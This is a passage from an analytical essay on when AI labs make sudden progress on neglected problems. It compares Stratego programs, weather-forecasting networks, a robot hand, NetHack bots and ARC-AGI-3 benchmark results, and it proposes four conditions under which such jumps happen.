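where *r* is the ordinary reward, *π*(*a*) is the player's probability of choosing the action, *π*ref(*a*) is the reference's probability, and *η* sets the price. Suppose *η* is 0.2 and the reference uses two actions equally often. A player who chooses one of them 90 percent of the time pays 0.2 × ln 1.8 = 0.12 points whenever it does so, and earns a bonus of 0.32 points for the other. This pulls the player back towards a mixture before the opponent has learned to punish the habit. In simple two-player games, the successive references provably approach a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

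In April 2022 DeepNash played 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and won 42. That put it third in both the yearly and the all-time rankings. It also won more than 97 percent of its games against earlier programs, which corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points.

Nobody can convert that lead into years, because the old championships recorded who won, not how fast programs were improving. Still, DeepNash took programs from amateur level to third place in one step, which is a large jump. It remained below the best human players. The project was also expensive, with 34 authors on DeepMind's paper and computing that rivals estimate cost millions of dollars.

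### A better program for a few thousand dollars

Six researchers at four American universities then built Ataraxos, the first Stratego program to beat a top human player convincingly. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program and knew that it would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

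Counting draws as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85 percent against Niemeijer, the most successful player in the game's history. DeepNash had a similar score on Gravon, 84 percent, but against a range of ranked players.

Ataraxos's main training took a week on 16 H100 GPUs, and a second network took four more days on four of them. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the main run used a 30th as many games as DeepNash's and cost about a 500th as much, so each game cost about a 17th as much to process. The team wrote a simulator that runs entirely on GPUs. They also trained only on moves that turned out much better or much worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and, to their surprise, improved play. Newer chips presumably lowered the cost too.

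Like DeepNash, Ataraxos damps its self-play, but it starts training with strong penalties and large changes, then gradually reduces both. The team had worked out this combination in earlier research co-authored by Noam Brown, who worked on Libratus and Pluribus.

Ataraxos also searches, which DeepNash could not do. Its second network learns from self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements from this network, plays out its candidate moves from each one, and shifts its choice towards the moves that did best. Sampling avoids considering all 10^33 arrangements. Ataraxos took about 1.3 seconds per move against Niemeijer.

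The same techniques produced the first superhuman program for a shorter version of Stratego and the best programs so far for two card games, Hanabi and dou dizhu. Stratego followed the same pattern as poker, where the later program, Pluribus, needed far less computing than Libratus. A large laboratory made the first major advance in Stratego, but it spent millions of dollars to compensate for a method that used computing inefficiently.

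Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map, offers a comparison case with no large lab involved. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four GPUs. Lisý and Schmid had both worked on the poker program DeepStack. The new program ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It learned through self-play, using only wins and losses, without a league like AlphaStar's. The result shows that a small team can now take a week to train a program that beats the best human players of a neglected game of this size. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, so the result doesn't show that AlphaStar's much larger training run was unnecessary.

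### Weather forecasting

Thousands of people work on weather forecasts, and national weather services own some of the world's largest computers, but until recently nearly all of them relied on numerical forecasting. This method divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of physics to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the date being forecast. A faster computer allows a finer grid, but *GraphCast* (2022) points out that forecasters could not directly use records of past weather to improve the model itself.

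Weather services combine old observations with a physical model to reconstruct the past state of the whole atmosphere at regular intervals, a process called reanalysis. DeepMind trained GraphCast, a neural network, on such a reconstruction. GraphCast forecasts hundreds of quantities for the next ten days on a grid of about a million points, in under a minute. It was more accurate than the best conventional system of its type on 90 percent of 1,380 targets. Huawei's forecasting model, Pangu-Weather, appeared at about the same time.

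The usual rule of thumb is that forecasts gain about one day of useful range per decade, so a six-day forecast is now roughly as reliable as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. At that rate of 2.4 hours a year, a 12-hour lead would equal five years of progress, and GraphCast would need a full day's lead to reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

The 90 percent figure measures how often GraphCast was better, not by how much, so it does not establish a lead of that size. A model that gained ten minutes on every target would be better on 100 percent of them but less than a month ahead of the trend. The clearer change from earlier practice is that a trained network can make a forecast without a supercomputer.

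Weather services adopted the approach quickly. DeepMind published GraphCast's code in July 2023. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) adapted the model to Canada's estimates of the current weather. It also lists a version that NOAA, the American weather agency, ran on its own data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) described its own neural network, AIFS, in 2024 and put it into regular operation in 2025, alongside its physical model.

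The computer Go field lacked the researchers and computers to match DeepMind right away. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had both, as well as an archive of weather data, and lacked only the machine-learning method. When a field lacks only the method, a newcomer can surprise established researchers but will find it hard to stay ahead of them.

### OpenAI's robot hand

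In October 2019 OpenAI showed a five-fingered robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. Any home computer can work out which turns solve a cube, but locating the cube and turning its faces without dropping it is hard.

A program can't practice millions of times on a real robot hand, which is slow and wears out. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, therefore trained their networks entirely in simulation. No simulator matches a real hand exactly, so they varied the simulated conditions, such as the size of the cube and the amount of friction. Training began with one set of conditions, and the range widened automatically as the program improved. A program that can handle thousands of different simulated hands has a good chance of handling a real one. The network also had a memory, and the program seemed to use its first moments with a new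 hand to adjust to it.

OpenAI's paper has 18 authors, about as many people as DeepMind had on AlphaGo, and the demonstration was impressive. But robot hands had no equivalent of Elo ratings or CASP, so it is impossible to tell how much the result improved on earlier work. It also didn't start a series like the one from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, and OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021.

That closure is only weak evidence that OpenAI couldn't solve the problem, because companies also drop projects when something else looks more profitable, and by then OpenAI had GPT-3. Still, new ideas were harder to test than in Go. AlphaGo's team could test an idea in thousands of exact copies of the game. OpenAI's simulator was only an approximation, so its researchers had to test each improvement again on a physical hand.

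### NetHack, where hand-written programs won

NetHack is a computer game from the 1980s in which a single character explores a dungeon, collects equipment, and must bring back an amulet from the lowest levels. Each game has a new dungeon, and death is permanent. Enthusiasts held a yearly tournament from 1999 to 2016, and another has since replaced it. The tournament's rules excluded bots, but players wrote them anyway. *LuckyMera* (2023) names BotHack as the first hand-written bot to win the game, mostly by exploiting a loophole that newer versions have closed.

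Facebook researchers released a learning environment for NetHack in 2020, and the NeurIPS conference on machine learning held a contest the following year. Entrants could train a program or write its rules by hand. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that the hand-written bots beat the trained ones by a large margin, and that no entry came close to winning the game. The best entry, AutoAscend, follows the highest-priority strategy that fits its situation. The contest was open to everyone, so it tested the learning methods of the time more than the resources of one company.

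The median score of the hand-written bots was over four times that of the learned ones. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, tried to close the gap. They changed AutoAscend's code to record which strategy it was following at each moment, then trained networks to imitate both the strategies and the individual actions. After further training with reinforcement learning, their best network scored 25 percent more than any earlier one. If the earlier networks had a quarter of AutoAscend's score, the new one would have only 31 percent of it. Larger networks and more data did not close the gap either.

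NetHack is a difficult target for a large laboratory, although it looks ideal because it runs fast, is free and keeps its own score. A game is very long, a single mistake can end it, and the score is a poor guide to winning. A program can collect points for a long time on the upper levels without learning anything that would help it reach the amulet and return. AlphaStar had a similar problem discovering new strategies, and relied on human games to get started.

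### ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark without a past

Scores can also rise quickly on a problem that nobody has neglected. In March 2026 the ARC Prize foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games. The best verified score for an AI system was 0.50 percent at the release and 30.16 percent in July. According to The Decoder, models had by then solved six of the 25 public demonstration games.

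ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for September. These results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features the model's developer designed. The costs are for a whole test run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

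| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Changing the harness raised Astra's best score by 37 points, more than the 33-point gap between Astra and July's best model. OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings switched on.

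In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer OpenAI model was the first to reach 100 percent. That would be 0.1 points above the earlier Astra model's best score on the Provider Adapter harness and 37.3 points above its best on the Standard harness.

These are large gains. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change, and had expected AI systems to need many more attempts than people even after they could solve the games. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC-AGI-3 still differs from Go. The benchmark was only six months old, so there was no earlier trend or plateau to break, and leading companies were already spending heavily on the general models that took the test. Scores should rise steeply from zero when a new benchmark measures something that existing models are about to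 learn.

### Four conditions for a jump

The successful cases suggest that four conditions help a large lab make fast progress: a computer can score each attempt automatically, a simulator or large archive supplies the training data, the important ideas have been published but not yet combined, and performance still improves with more computing power.

| Problem | Automatic scoring | Simulator or archive | Ideas to combine | Room for computing | Result |
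|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Simulator | Yes | Yes | Superhuman |
| Poker | Yes | Simulator | Yes | Some | Superhuman, mostly through universities |
| StarCraft II | Yes | Both | Yes | Yes | Grandmaster |
| Protein structure | Yes | Archive | Yes | Yes | Accurate for most single proteins |
| Stratego | Yes | Simulator | Partly | Yes | Expert, later superhuman |
| Weather | Yes | Archive | Yes | Yes | Better on 90 percent of targets |
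| Robot hand | Partly | Imperfect simulator | Yes | Yes | One demonstration |
| NetHack | Partly | Simulator | Yes | Doubtful | No jump |

The table makes the evidence look tidier than it is. Someone who knows the results will tend to fill in the columns to match them, and the conditions come from some of the same cases they are supposed to explain. Scoring and data are the easiest conditions to judge in advance. For example, anyone could have seen in 2015 that Go had a perfect simulator, or in 2018 that robot hands didn't.

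It is much harder to know whether the published ideas are sufficient. DeepMind had to invent parts of AlphaFold 2, and the best way to damp self-play in Stratego was developed after DeepNash. Even Rémi Coulom, who knew the computer Go literature as well as anyone, badly misjudged how close his field was to beating top professionals.

Small experiments can show in advance whether more computing is likely to help. In 2014, the Toronto and Google team's tests showed that larger networks played Go far better than small ones, which strongly suggested that a bigger effort would be worthwhile. Piterbarg and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment in NetHack and got the opposite result. There was also a warning in poker, when Libratus's compute-intensive blueprint failed to beat the previous champion on its own. A laboratory choosing its next problem would learn more from a few weeks of such tests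 than from how long progress has stalled.

### Two problems that still look neglected

The conditions are more useful if they can help predict the outcome of problems that are still open. StarCraft II under human limits and the structure of RNA complexes are good test cases because the conditions suggest opposite outcomes for them.

In StarCraft II, AlphaStar's 2019 ranking was still the milestone in 2025, and beating the best players in a long match under human limits remains an open challenge. The winner of each game can be determined automatically, and the simulator and many human games are public. Several newer ideas, including the damping and the sampled search from Stratego, seem ready to combine with AlphaStar's league. Repeating AlphaStar's training would cost a few million dollars at most, and a large company could easily afford ten times as much. If one tried, it would probably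 succeed within a year or two. The main obstacle is that no company has an obvious reason to want this result. Tencent's partial copy in 2020 suggests that hobbyists cannot easily supply the computing power.

RNA complexes are arguably the more important problem but, after the poor results at CASP16, the less promising one. CASP can score predictions only as fast as experimenters solve new structures. The archive of known structures is the weakest point, since predictions still depend on finding a similar structure in it. No simulator can generate reliable examples the way self-play does for Go. More GPUs and a better network would therefore probably bring only moderate gains.

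Drug companies' confidential structures made OpenFold3 considerably more accurate, so money could still help if it paid for experiments to determine more structures. A laboratory that wanted a large improvement in RNA structure prediction should probably begin by producing data, which takes longer than training a network and gives competitors time to notice.

### General models and purpose-built systems

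AlphaGo, GraphCast and Ataraxos each do one kind of task. By 2025 general language models were competing with such systems on problems they had not been built for. That year 1,455 teams entered ARC Prize's contest on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. The best purpose-built entry solved 24 percent of the tasks at 20 cents per task, while Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6 percent at $2.20 per task. The test sets differed and contestants faced strict computing limits, so the comparison somewhat favours the general model. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, had reached 90.4 percent by July 2026.

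The two categories also overlap. In 2026, ARC Prize awarded Tufa Labs its first milestone prize for open-source ARC-AGI-3 programs. The winning entry uses a small general language model, which plays each game by writing and running Python code.

Purpose-built systems keep their advantage where there is an exact simulator or a good archive and people need fast, cheap answers. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train, which is less than the cost of one run of Astra through ARC-AGI-3.

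General models make the effort-adjusted trend much harder to calculate. DeepMind's spending on AlphaGo went toward Go, but OpenAI developed Astra for many purposes, and it is unclear how much of the cost belongs to any one of them. Counting the whole cost would make every problem that Astra can attempt look crowded, while counting only the $26,000 for the test would make a tiny effort look implausibly productive, so neither is a sensible basis for extrapolation.

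General models also change who can make the first serious attempt. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each ARC-AGI-3 game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding paths, then added one for combat and another for predicting patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. NetHack enthusiasts did this sort of work by hand for years. ARC Prize cautions that its games are small and predictable and have definite goals, unlike most problems outside a benchmark. When a neglected problem has those features, one person with a general model may be able to try what once took a team at DeepMind.
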